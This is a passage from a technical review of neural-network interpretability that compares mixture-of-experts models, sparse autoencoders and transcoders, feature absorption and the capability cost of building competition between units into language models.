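In a mixture-of-experts model, whole groups of neurons compete, rather than individual neurons as in the networks described so far. The model replaces each MLP layer with several smaller MLPs, called experts, and a component called the router selects a few of them to process each token.

Competition between experts goes back to Jacobs and colleagues in 1991, whose network blended the outputs of all its experts, according to *Mixture of Tokens* (2023). In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues ran only the few experts that a router ranked highest, which let them train a language model with over 100 billion parameters. They and later developers did this for efficiency, because the total number of parameters can grow while the computation per token stays about the same. If competition between experts also makes neurons easier to interpret, that benefit requires no additional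 loss of capability.

### How the router chooses

The router multiplies the token's vector h by a matrix, which gives each expert a score. It keeps the k highest scores and usually turns them into weights gᵢ with a softmax. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs:

output = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(h)

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The first two run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the third expert's score rises to 3, it gets a weight of 0.73, the first expert's weight falls to 0.27, and the second expert no longer runs, although its score hasn't changed.

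*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) shows that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one wide, sparse MLP layer. We can place all the experts' neurons side by side and multiply each activation by its expert's routing weight. Eight experts with 2,048 neurons each then form a layer of 16,384 neurons, of which at most 4,096 are active when the router selects two experts. Selecting k experts is therefore a k-winners rule applied to blocks of neurons. The neurons within a selected block don't compete, so all 2,048 can be active at once.

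Experts can also die like single units. An expert that wins often gets more training and so wins more, until a few experts process almost everything. Developers usually prevent this with a load-balancing penalty. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, give its standard form as

penalty = α N Σₑ fₑ Pₑ

where N is the number of experts, fₑ is the share of inputs that expert e receives, Pₑ is its average probability under the router, and α sets the strength. With four equally used experts, the penalty is α. If one expert takes everything with certainty, it is 4α.

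Balancing the load across experts may make them harder to interpret, as it does for single units. OLMoE, an open language model, runs 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so perfect balance would give every expert an eighth of all tokens. Few topics make up that much of ordinary text, so most experts would have to handle either several topics or something very general, such as punctuation.

### Less superposition in toy networks

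Chaudhari and colleagues added experts to the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition. Their dense network had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The mixture-of-experts versions divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. They measured superposition by the number of features represented per dimension, where a value above 1 indicates superposition. This value was highest in the dense network and fell as the number of experts grew. One reason is that features routed to different experts can't interfere with each other.

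The dense network reconstructed the features better at every level of feature sparsity, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, although the gap narrowed with more experts. This fits poorly with the abstract's suggestion that interpretability may come "without sacrificing performance". But the networks had equal total parameters, and the mixture-of-experts networks used only four or five of their 20 dimensions on each input, so they did much less computation.

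The trend with the number of experts is less certain than the difference between the dense network and the networks with experts. The networks with 4, 10 and 20 experts ran k = 1, 2 and 5 of them at a time, and the formula for features per dimension weights each expert by its use and then divides by k. The paper describes these weights both as the probability that an expert is used and as its average gating weight. The probabilities sum to k, so dividing by k is correct for them. Gating weights sum to 1, so if the calculation used them, the formula understates superposition fivefold in the network with 20 experts. The comparison between the dense network and the one with four experts is unaffected because k is 1. In separate experiments where k was always 1, adding experts also reduced superposition, but it increased the total number of parameters too.

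Chaudhari and colleagues use "more monosemantic" to mean that a network has less superposition, and they state that they don't measure whether features align with neurons. An expert whose features were rotated by 45°, as in the earlier two-feature example, would therefore count as fully monosemantic. The distinction between low superposition and alignment with neurons disappears only in an expert with a single dimension.

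Even by this definition, many experts weren't monosemantic for any feature. In another experiment, 100 networks each had ten experts with ten dimensions apiece, enough in total for all 100 features. Yet 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature without superposition. This is probably because only one expert ran on each input, and it had to reconstruct every feature present without using the other experts' dimensions.

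### Probing experts in language models

Herbst and colleagues looked for a similar effect in six mixture-of-experts and six dense language models. They used k-sparse probes to detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX subscripts, function calls in code and words in capitals. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples, and trained probes on up to 64 neurons from every layer or expert. They reported the best result in each model.

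The best experts often had a nearly perfect F1 with a single neuron, while dense models usually needed several neurons to score well. To check whether this was due to size, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE, which has about 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token, with the dense OLMo-7B. OLMoE's neurons did clearly better, though the dense model uses seven times as many parameters per token. Models that activate a smaller share of their experts also tended to score higher. For example, Mixtral, which activates 2 of its 8 experts, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates 8 of 128.

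Two features of the method favour experts, however. First, each expert's probe used only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. This choice is defensible, since an expert has no effect on tokens it doesn't receive, but the filtering alone can produce a high score. Suppose an expert receives 900 of the 2,500 positive examples and 100 of the 2,500 negative ones. Unless the classes are rebalanced, a probe that always predicts "yes" has an F1 of 0.95, even if the neuron contains no information. The same probe has an F1 of 0.51 on all 5,000 tokens if those that don't reach the expert are counted as "no", because it misses the 1,600 positive examples that went elsewhere.

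Second, the best of many experts is likely to look good partly by luck. The table shows how many candidate layers or experts there were for each concept.

| Model | Share of experts active | Layers or experts to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 13% | 768 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 13% | 1,024 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 9% | 1,848 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 6% | 3,055 |
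| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6% | 6,144 |

Filtering makes lucky scores more likely because it leaves small test sets. An expert that received 40 of the 5,000 tokens would have only ten in its test set. A neuron that classifies 80% of tokens correctly gets all ten right about 11% of the time, so among 100 experts with such a neuron, at least one would almost certainly get a perfect score. The comparison with OLMo-7B doesn't control for this, since OLMoE has 32 times as many candidates. The trend with routing sparsity doesn't control for it either, because the sparser models generally have more experts to search.

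The effect may still be real despite these problems. A fairer test would choose the best expert using one set of tokens and measure its score on another, counting its neurons' activations as zero on tokens the router doesn't send to it. Until someone runs this test, the probing results are at best weak evidence of how many meanings a typical expert neuron has.

### One expert, several jobs

Herbst and colleagues also propose treating whole experts as the units to interpret. They had a language model describe experts from the passages on which each had the largest effect, and most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes vocabulary from role-playing games. They then used the descriptions to write test sentences for 30 experts. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors to the predicted word,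 which is good evidence because OLMoE runs only an eighth of its experts on each token. The same experts went unused on 80% of control prompts, but this is weaker evidence because a randomly chosen expert goes unused on 87.5% of tokens.

In one of the failures, an expert in layer 11 was described as predicting the second half of common abbreviations. This fitted 11 of the 20 passages, because those 11 contained "i.e.", but the expert also completed file paths, web addresses and ordinary words such as "jungle".

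In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that this is normal. They tested whether each expert specialises in one coherent domain, such as medicine, or handles a collection of narrow and mostly unrelated topics, which they call superposed specialisation. They used sparse autoencoder features to predict the router's choices in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. They then took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection and grouped those features' descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

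An expert's 20 features fell into 10.8 clusters on average in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so experts are somewhat coherent, but far less than if each covered a single topic. The prediction that a coherent expert would occupy exactly one cluster is too strict, though, because a domain as broad as medicine could easily cover several. Clustering by meaning can also miss a shared function, since an expert that closes brackets might respond to text on many subjects. Still, some experts' descriptions are hard to unify, such as one that covers both C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

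Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons for such mixtures. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference, just as rare features can share a neuron. And if a training batch covers only a few subjects, load balancing forces the router to spread each subject across many experts. The second reason seems weak for OLMoE unless the load-balancing penalty applies to smaller parts of the batch, because a full batch contains about 4 million tokens, equivalent to a thousand documents of 4,000 tokens each. A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on batch size, is that each expert must process an eighth of all tokens.

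They then generated descriptions of each expert from passages grouped by feature, so that a description could list several topics. The table compares these descriptions with those from their version of Herbst and colleagues' method and with a list of the 100 tokens that most often go to each expert. The scores are F1 values for predicting whether the router chose the expert.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
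|---|---|---|
| Descriptions grouped by feature | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |

These scores are far below the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. In the original test, half the examples were positive, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15% positives, which lowers that baseline to 0.26. A description that identifies 80% of positives and wrongly accepts 20% of negatives would score 0.80 on the first mix and 0.55 on the second. The original test also drew its positive examples from an expert's strongest effects, whereas Lasy and colleagues used ordinary passages routed to the expert.

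An expert that handles many topics could still contain readable neurons. Each OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, more than enough to give ten topics separate neurons. RouterInterp is therefore stronger evidence against treating an expert as a unit of meaning than against the probing results. However, two topics that never occur together could share a neuron.

Each layer of OLMoE can route a token to any of about 4.4 billion sets of 8 experts. Lasy and colleagues suggest that these sets, or a token's path through the layers, may be easier to interpret than single experts.

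### Experts designed to be readable

Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X, a mixture of experts, to be interpretable. Its experts use ReLU instead of GELU, and its router favours the experts predicted to have the fewest active neurons. Computing every activation to find those experts would mean running all of them, which routing is meant to avoid, so the router estimates the mean μ and spread σ of the inputs to each expert's ReLUs from simple statistics of the expert's weights. If those inputs follow a bell curve, the share of active neurons is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An expert with μ/σ = −1 would have about 16% of its neurons active, and one with μ/σ = 0 would have half.

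The design was tested on models trained to predict chess moves, where the position of the pieces gives a known set of properties to look for. Coverage is found by taking the best F1 score that any single neuron achieves for each property, then averaging those scores across properties. Reconstruction measures how well the board can be recovered from the neurons together.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
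|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet (two versions) | 0.210, 0.212 | 0.312, 0.283 | 0.528, 0.482 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The ordinary mixture of experts already scores better than the dense model on both measures, without a higher loss. But it has 16,384 neurons per layer, compared with 4,096 in the dense model, and having more candidates again raises coverage. In a preliminary experiment by the same group, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than anything in the table. The set-ups may not be fully comparable, but width may therefore explain more of the gain than routing does.

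Most of MoE-X's further improvement comes from ReLU, which doesn't make neurons compete. Switching the experts to ReLU raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829 and cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. Adding the new router raised reconstruction only to 0.840. With GELU experts, the new router lowered coverage from 0.424 to 0.404.

On ordinary web text, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for GPT-2 Small and 18.4 for a standard mixture of experts. MoE-X used 180 million parameters per token and GPT-2 used 124 million, so they weren't compared at equal compute. Automatic descriptions of its neurons were about as accurate as those of sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2, and a larger MoE-X did better. The evidence is fairly good because the test drew examples evenly from all levels of activation, not only the strongest.

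Monet, by Park and colleagues, uses a very large number of small experts. There is some evidence that having more experts helps interpretability. In an image classifier, *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) tested specialisation by removing one expert at a time and checking which classes lost accuracy. With more experts, the loss was more often confined to one class. Lasy and colleagues also cite Monet as evidence that routing becomes more interpretable as the number of experts grows. On chess, however, both versions of Monet had lower coverage than the dense GELU model. Yang and colleagues suspect that this is because Monet forms its experts by combining entries from two lists, which ties the experts' scores together, but they didn't test this.

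Routing may make a layer's output harder to interpret, even if it makes the neurons inside experts easier to interpret. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of 19-layer model on 10 billion tokens of science and code. In an ordinary mixture of experts, all the chosen experts add their results to the same 768 output coordinates. In the new design, each of 768 experts writes to its own coordinate, and 38 of them run on each token.

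A language model described each coordinate from the passages that activated it most strongly, then rated how well the description fitted new passages. The score is (r − q)/(1 − q), where r is the average rating and q is the rating for a description borrowed from another coordinate. A score of 0 means the description fits no better than a borrowed one.

| Model | Readability of output coordinates | Cross-entropy loss |
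|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.375 | 2.452 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.268 | 2.22 |
| One coordinate per expert | 0.523 | 2.417 |

The ordinary mixture of experts predicted text best but had the least readable outputs. Giving each expert its own coordinate made the outputs much more readable but removed most of the improvement in loss. The readability scores depend on strong activations and come from one trained model of each kind. They don't directly measure how readable the hidden neurons are, since each of the new experts mixes eight of them into its single output.

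### Experts with a single neuron

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each expert to one neuron, which turns competition between experts back into competition between neurons. The design, called sgatlin, computes

output = Σᵢ gᵢ (uᵢ · h) vᵢ

where uᵢ and vᵢ are a neuron's input and output weights, gᵢ is its gating weight, and the sum covers only the winners. The neurons have no activation function, so choosing the winners is the layer's main source of nonlinearity. Each layer has 16 parallel groups with 8 winners each.

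The TopK layers of the Sparse Transformer compute every neuron's activation to find the winners. In this layer, the router instead computes two lists of scores and scores each neuron by adding one entry from each list. Two lists of 100 scores are therefore enough to rank 10,000 neurons. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the feedforward parameters are active on each token.

Schug reports that the design had better perplexity than dense layers and two other kinds of expert layer across four matched compute budgets, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. In 1.2-billion-parameter models at the largest budget, sgatlin had a perplexity of 18.2. Adding an activation function raised it to between 20.6 and 21.1, depending on the function. Strong competition between neurons is therefore compatible with good performance for the compute used, at least at this fairly small scale.

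The evidence on interpretability comes from a much smaller, four-layer model trained on TinyStories. Schug compared the sets of winners by the angle between their gating weights, and didn't label individual neurons. Similar sets often handled similar words. The winners for "dog" resembled those for "cat", "bunny" and "kitten", and the winners for one character's name resembled those for other names. The nearest matches for "wore" were distant and had no obvious connection.

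In a causal test, Schug took prompts such as "The turtle was" and replaced the gating weights with those from a prompt about a different noun. This moved the prediction part of the way towards the other noun's usual adjective. The effect was stronger when Schug replaced the weights at the noun than at the last word.

These results suggest that the choice of winners carries meaning, but they don't show that each neuron has only one meaning. The study had no dense model for comparison, so similar words might produce equally similar patterns in ordinary neurons. The neurons also have no ReLU, so each one's contribution can be positive or negative and could have a different meaning for each sign, as most units in the ParityTransformer do. sgatlin's router combines two lists, the kind of arrangement Yang and colleagues blame for Monet's low scores. Schug found that neurons sharing an entry from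 a list tend to win together, so part of the similarity between sets of winners may come from the router's design.

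## Applying the competition after training

Building competition into a language model changes how it learns. The main alternative is to leave the model unchanged and train a second network, whose units compete, to reconstruct the model's activations. Bricken and colleagues did this using sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty. Many later versions use a k-winners rule instead.

### Autoencoders and transcoders

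Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, kept only the k most active hidden units of an autoencoder and used the result to classify images. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied the same rule to the activations of GPT-2 Small and GPT-4. To rewrite an activation vector x, their TopK sparse autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

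x̂ = W_dec z + b

and training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The vector z holds the activations of the autoencoder's units, which usually far outnumber the entries of x. Each unit has a learned direction, its column of W_dec. The reconstruction x̂ is b plus the winners' directions, each scaled by its unit's activation.

This can undo superposition. In the earlier example, three features have directions 120° apart in a plane. An autoencoder for this example could have one unit per direction, with k = 1 and b = 0. An input of (2, 0), which is feature 1 at strength 2, gives the three units values of 2, −1 and −1. Only the first unit stays active, and the reconstruction is exactly (2, 0). Each of the three new units represents one feature, whereas both of the original coordinates were polysemantic.

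Spratling and Johnson's objection to a fixed k applies here too. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) therefore limits the total number of active units across a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more units than a simple one. At the same average number of active units, this reconstructed activations more accurately than using a fixed k for each input.

An autoencoder describes a vector but not how the model computed it. A transcoder imitates the computation. If an MLP layer turns h into y, the transcoder computes

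ŷ = W_out TopK(W_in h + b_in) + b_out

and training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖². Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used a ReLU and an L1 penalty instead of TopK. With either version, the direct effect of one unit on a unit in a later layer is the first unit's activation times the dot product of two weight vectors, the one it writes and the one the later unit reads. The dot product is the same for every input, so it describes a general connection between the units. By tracing such connections, Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that a unit for GPT-2 Small fires on semicolons in citations, and only afterwards read the passages that activated it, which confirmed the guess.

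### The price of leaving the model alone

This approach has drawbacks for researchers, but the language model loses no capability because its weights never change. Users run the original model, and researchers attach the second network only to study that model.

The first drawback is reconstruction error. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their largest autoencoder, which has 16 million units, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scores much better on a more common measure, avoiding 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by setting those activations to zero. The replacement is only a test, so it doesn't affect GPT-4's users. But it shows that the autoencoder misses things GPT-4 uses, so an explanation based only on the autoencoder's units is incomplete.

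Training the autoencoders also takes extra computation. The largest one trained on 40 billion tokens to cover a single layer. An autoencoder with 131,072 units for one layer of GPT-2 Small has about 200 million weights, more than the 124 million in GPT-2 Small itself. Larger language models need autoencoders with more units to reach the same error.

The most serious problem for interpretation is that the units may not be the model's own, even when the reconstruction error is low. An infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct every possible vector perfectly by giving each its own unit, without explaining anything. Units also vary between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting points. With 32,000 units, about 30% had a close match in the other run, but with a million units only about 2% did.

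### Feature absorption

Pressure to use few units can also make a unit miss cases that its label should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. It happens when one feature always occurs with a more general one. For example, "the word is *short*" always occurs with "the word starts with S".

Suppose the general feature has the direction (1, 0) and the specific one (0, 1). Most words that start with S then give (1, 0), and "short" gives (1, 1). We would like one unit for each feature, with both firing on "short". But two other units reconstruct every input just as well:

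| Unit | Reads | Writes | Activation on "snake" | Activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The second unit has absorbed the general feature, so "short" needs only one active unit. If a quarter of inputs have the general feature and a twentieth also have the specific one, the average total activation falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and so does the L1 penalty, if one is used. With a k-winners rule, absorption frees one of the k active places for another feature, which lowers the reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in toy experiments with both methods.

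They also found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested. One for Gemma 2 2B has a unit that detects words starting with S fairly well (F1 of 0.81) but doesn't fire on "short". A unit for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first unit's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that feature. Removing the "starts with S" component from its direction eliminated most of its effect on the model's spelling answers, which is good evidence that the model was using that component.

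Absorption was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders, so adding units doesn't fix it. Someone using a unit to detect deceptive behaviour could miss cases for no obvious reason, even if every example that activates the unit fits its label.

Built-in competition creates a similar incentive for absorption, because a neuron that does two jobs frees a place for another. The ParityTransformer nevertheless had almost no absorption. Korznikov and colleagues' AutoInterp test would probably miss absorption in the Sparse Transformer, because it samples examples where a neuron is silent without looking for ones where the neuron should have fired.

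### Recovering known neurons

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which units an autoencoder should find. In the Sparse Transformer, researchers can check the learned units against the true ones, because the output of each MLP layer is a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each winning neuron. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on the third of its five layers, each with 8,192 units and eight winners to match the layer. For each true neuron, they found the learned unit whose output vector had the highest cosine similarity to the neuron's, then averaged these similarities.

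| Method | Winners | Reconstruction error | Similarity to true output vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 8 | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 8 | 0.010 | 0.709 |
| Autoencoder | 16 | 0.025 | 0.469 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 0.007 | 0.720 |

The error is a share of the output's total variation. A similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45°, and 0.465 to 62°. For comparison, 8,192 random directions in a 256-dimensional space would score about 0.24. The autoencoder reproduced the layer's output with an error of under 4%, but its units were closer to chance than to the true neurons. Doubling the number of winners cut the error by a third but barely improved the match. This is strong evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct a layer's output accurately without finding the model's own units.

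The transcoder does better, with an average of 0.709, but that average could mean that most neurons have a moderately good match, or that about 60% have an exact match and the rest do no better than chance.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that imitating a computation constrains the units more than reconstructing its output does. They note that the autoencoder should have had the easier task, since it receives the vector it has to reproduce and the true vectors are a possible solution for its decoder. But its encoder has to work out from the output alone which eight neurons fired. With 8,192 overlapping vectors in 256 dimensions, one matrix multiplication followed by TopK may not be able to do this. The transcoder receives the layer's input and has almost exactly the same form as the layer, so it can in principle copy the layer.

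The transcoder also did better with 4 or 16 winners and with two other sparsity rules, one of them BatchTopK. These versions don't exactly match the layer they imitate, but like it, they are wide, one-layer networks with sparse units. A dense MLP layer is much less like a transcoder, so recovery could be considerably worse there.

### Compressing the sparse layer

Korznikov and colleagues also ran the process in reverse. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the same sparse layer, which has eight times as many, and reached an error of 0.078. To see how the dense neurons represented the sparse ones, they averaged each dense neuron's activation over the inputs on which a given sparse neuron fired. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total for a typical sparse neuron, while about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the total for a typical dense neuron.

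One dense neuron mixes four sparse neurons with unrelated roles. They fire on "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and promote body parts, verbs, words such as "again", and expressions of time. The weights show the same mixing. A dense neuron's weight vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the weighted average of its sparse neurons' vectors, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the neurons.

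Most of the contrast between 20 and 150, which the paper presents as a signature of superposition, follows from the layer sizes. If each of 8,192 sparse neurons uses 20 dense ones, each of the 1,024 dense neurons must contribute to 160 sparse ones on average. The more informative result is that each sparse neuron uses only 2% of the dense layer, so each feature stays fairly concentrated. The figure of 150 may also be too high, because up to seven other sparse neurons fire at the same time and account for some of the dense activity.

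The experiment nevertheless shows how a shortage of neurons can produce polysemanticity in a layer that learned from real language. The dense layer would also make a better test of feature recovery, because recovering features from it is much closer to the problem in ordinary models. Researchers could train an autoencoder and a transcoder on it and check whether they find the 8,192 sparse neurons.

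### Circuits in the ordinary neuron basis

Researchers adopted autoencoders largely because they considered neurons a poor basis for interpretation. Arora and colleagues argue that part of the case against neurons came from weak comparisons. Earlier circuit studies often used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, after the second weight matrix, which have no privileged basis. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those coordinates.

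The same objection applies to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025), in which Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues took the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech in Gemma 2 2B. All four parts of speech shared about 38% of these units in the base model and about 18% in an autoencoder with 16,000 units. The base model's "neurons" were coordinates of its hidden state, so the result doesn't show that autoencoder units are better than MLP neurons.

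Arora and colleagues also used a better method for estimating how much each neuron contributes to an answer. On their subject-verb agreement test, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching circuits built from autoencoder units. An earlier result had favoured transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, and found that a handful of transcoder units recovered most of the model's performance, while matching that took many more neurons. But they ranked units by how much their activation varied, not by their effect on the answer. Their own results suggest that this is a poor way to choose a circuit, since performance dropped sharply when they added the transcoder's 24th unit.

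Shabalin and Piotrowski applied competition after training by keeping roughly the 50 most active neurons in a layer and setting the rest to zero. This alone made the model's predictions worse. After they trained one linear map to correct the layer's output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than those made with a transcoder, even though the transcoder reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore seems to matter little for the model's behaviour.

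Many transcoder units also closely match a single neuron. In the later layers of several models, these units account for about half of all transcoder activations or more. In the layer examined most closely, they typically fire about a third as often as the neurons they match. This fits the finding that neurons are coherent at their strongest activations and mixed at weaker ones, since a transcoder could keep only the coherent part. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only units matching a neuron recur reliably between training runs, but in their widest transcoders about half of the 22,000 recurring units match no single neuron.

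### Small circuits and single meanings

If ordinary neurons already give small circuits, small circuits are a weak reason to build competition into a model. But a small circuit doesn't imply that each of its neurons has only one meaning. The agreement test compares singular and plural versions of a few English sentence patterns, so it counts the neurons that help to tell the two apart. One of the most important neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuit has negative activations on plural English subjects such as "they". Its positive activations seem to mark Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to", though less cleanly. The test contains no Spanish or Portuguese, so this second meaning doesn't make the circuit larger.

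Their circuits are also hard to read. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They had already excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset because they are always active. Some neurons still have a clear role. Rescaling one neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions.

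Built-in competition could therefore still provide neurons that the model itself computes with and that keep one meaning in any text and at any activation strength. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results on two-word phrases suggest how far ordinary neurons are from this. The transcoder unit chosen for a phrase had that phrase in its strongest example 76% of the time. For neurons, the figure was close to zero in dense models and 20% in Gemma 4 26B, a mixture of experts. Competition between experts may have raised that figure, but so may the model's much larger number of neurons.

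A fair test would compare the Sparse Transformer with a transcoder trained on the dense model that has the same loss. Both would use 8,192 units and eight winners per layer. Raters would need to see examples from each unit's whole range of activation, and cases where the unit should fire but doesn't. If the transcoder's units did equally well, the remaining advantage of built-in competition would be that it leaves no reconstruction error.

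## What competition costs in capability

The capability tax is the performance a model loses, or the extra resources it needs, because its designers made it interpretable. Researchers can measure it by giving an interpretable model and an ordinary one the same resources and comparing their losses, or by training both to the same loss and comparing the resources used. The result depends heavily on which resource they count.

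Korznikov and colleagues found that the Sparse Transformer needs 8,192 neurons per MLP layer to match a dense model with 1,024, which means eight times as many MLP parameters. The model uses the whole first weight matrix to find the eight winning neurons, but the second matrix only has to process those eight. If the software skipped the zeros, an MLP layer would therefore need about four times as many multiplications per token as in the dense model. Developers of mixture-of-experts models often count only the parameters of the experts that run. If we counted only the neurons that fire, the Sparse Transformer would appear to need 128 times less MLP computation than the dense model, with 8 neurons per layer instead of 1,024.

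All these figures describe the same two models. Total parameters matter most to a developer who is short of memory, training compute to one with a limited budget, and the compute needed to run the model on each token to one with many users.

### From a loss gap to a model size

The gap between two losses is the logarithm of the ratio of the perplexities. In the best case, self-ablation raised perplexity from 5.73 to 6.47, according to Ferrao and colleagues. The loss therefore rose by

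ln(6.47 / 5.73) = 1.867 − 1.746 ≈ 0.12 nats

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A rise of 0.12 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 11%.

To judge whether that is a lot, we can ask how much larger a model would have to be to make up for it. If loss is proportional to N^(−a), where N is some measure of size, then lowering the loss from L₂ to L₁ requires multiplying N by

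(L₂ / L₁)^(1/a)

Korznikov and colleagues estimated a = 0.038 for the width of the MLP layers, using models trained on the same kind of children's stories. With that value, the factor is (1.867 / 1.746)^(1/0.038), or about 6, so an ordinary model with MLP layers a sixth as wide might predict text as well as the self-ablating model does. This estimate is rough because the two groups used different architectures and the fitted formula is itself approximate. By the same formula, making up for even a 1% rise in loss takes about 30% more width.

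Stronger competition did not increase the capability lost to self-ablation. In the global version, perplexity fell from 6.97 with eight winners to 6.49 with one, and in the local version it stayed between 6.47 and 6.58. Ferrao and colleagues give only one figure for each setting, so chance may explain part of the trend. The trend may also not apply to models that, unlike these, keep the competition rule after training.

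The table puts the designs side by side, with perplexities converted to nats.

| Design | Compared with | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU alone | Dense model | Performs like a model 30–50% smaller |
| SoLU with LayerNorm | Dense model without the extra LayerNorm | Equivalent size within 5% |
| Sparse Transformer, 8 winners | Dense model with the same loss | 8 times the MLP width |
| Self-ablating transformers | Ordinary model with the same running cost | 0.12–0.20 nats |
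| k-winner hidden states, 1 billion parameters | Ordinary model | 0.22 nats |
| ParityTransformer | Dense models with similar test scores | 8–14 times the training compute |
| MoE-X | Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.05 nats |
| One output coordinate per expert | Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.20 nats |
| sgatlin | Dense model with the same compute | None (lower perplexity) |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Dense models of similar capability | 100–1,000 times the training and running compute |
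| Autoencoder added after training | The original model | None for users |

The rows can't be ranked against each other. A loss in nats depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so 0.2 nats on children's stories is not the same loss of ability as 0.2 nats on scientific papers. Several designs also change other things besides the competition between units. Of the built-in designs, SoLU with LayerNorm and sgatlin have the smallest losses. SoLU with LayerNorm may achieve this by letting suppressed features back through, and sgatlin does it by having a very large number of neurons and running few of them.

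### Weight-sparse transformers

The design in the table that loses the most capability is also the one researchers have traced in the most detail. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published it in November 2025, and it mainly restricts connections rather than activity. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. This makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons, because each extra neuron uses up scarce connections.

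The training method applies a kind of k-winners rule to weights. After each training step, it keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. Zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a later update can make one large enough to keep. Training starts with a dense model and gradually reduces the number of weights kept, usually over the first half of the run. The training data was Python code written by GPT-4 models.

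The rule that keeps only the largest quarter of activations is a mild form of competition and has only a supporting role. Weight sparsity has some of the same effects without any competition. As the weights became sparser, activity in the residual stream became more concentrated in a few coordinates. With sparse weights, a model could also keep more units active before they became polysemantic. The two constraints therefore partly substitute for each other, and a design that relies on competition alone probably needs a much stricter limit on activity.

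To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a pruning algorithm learns which nodes to keep and fixes the others at their average activations. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. The algorithm looks for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. The score is the number of connections in that circuit.

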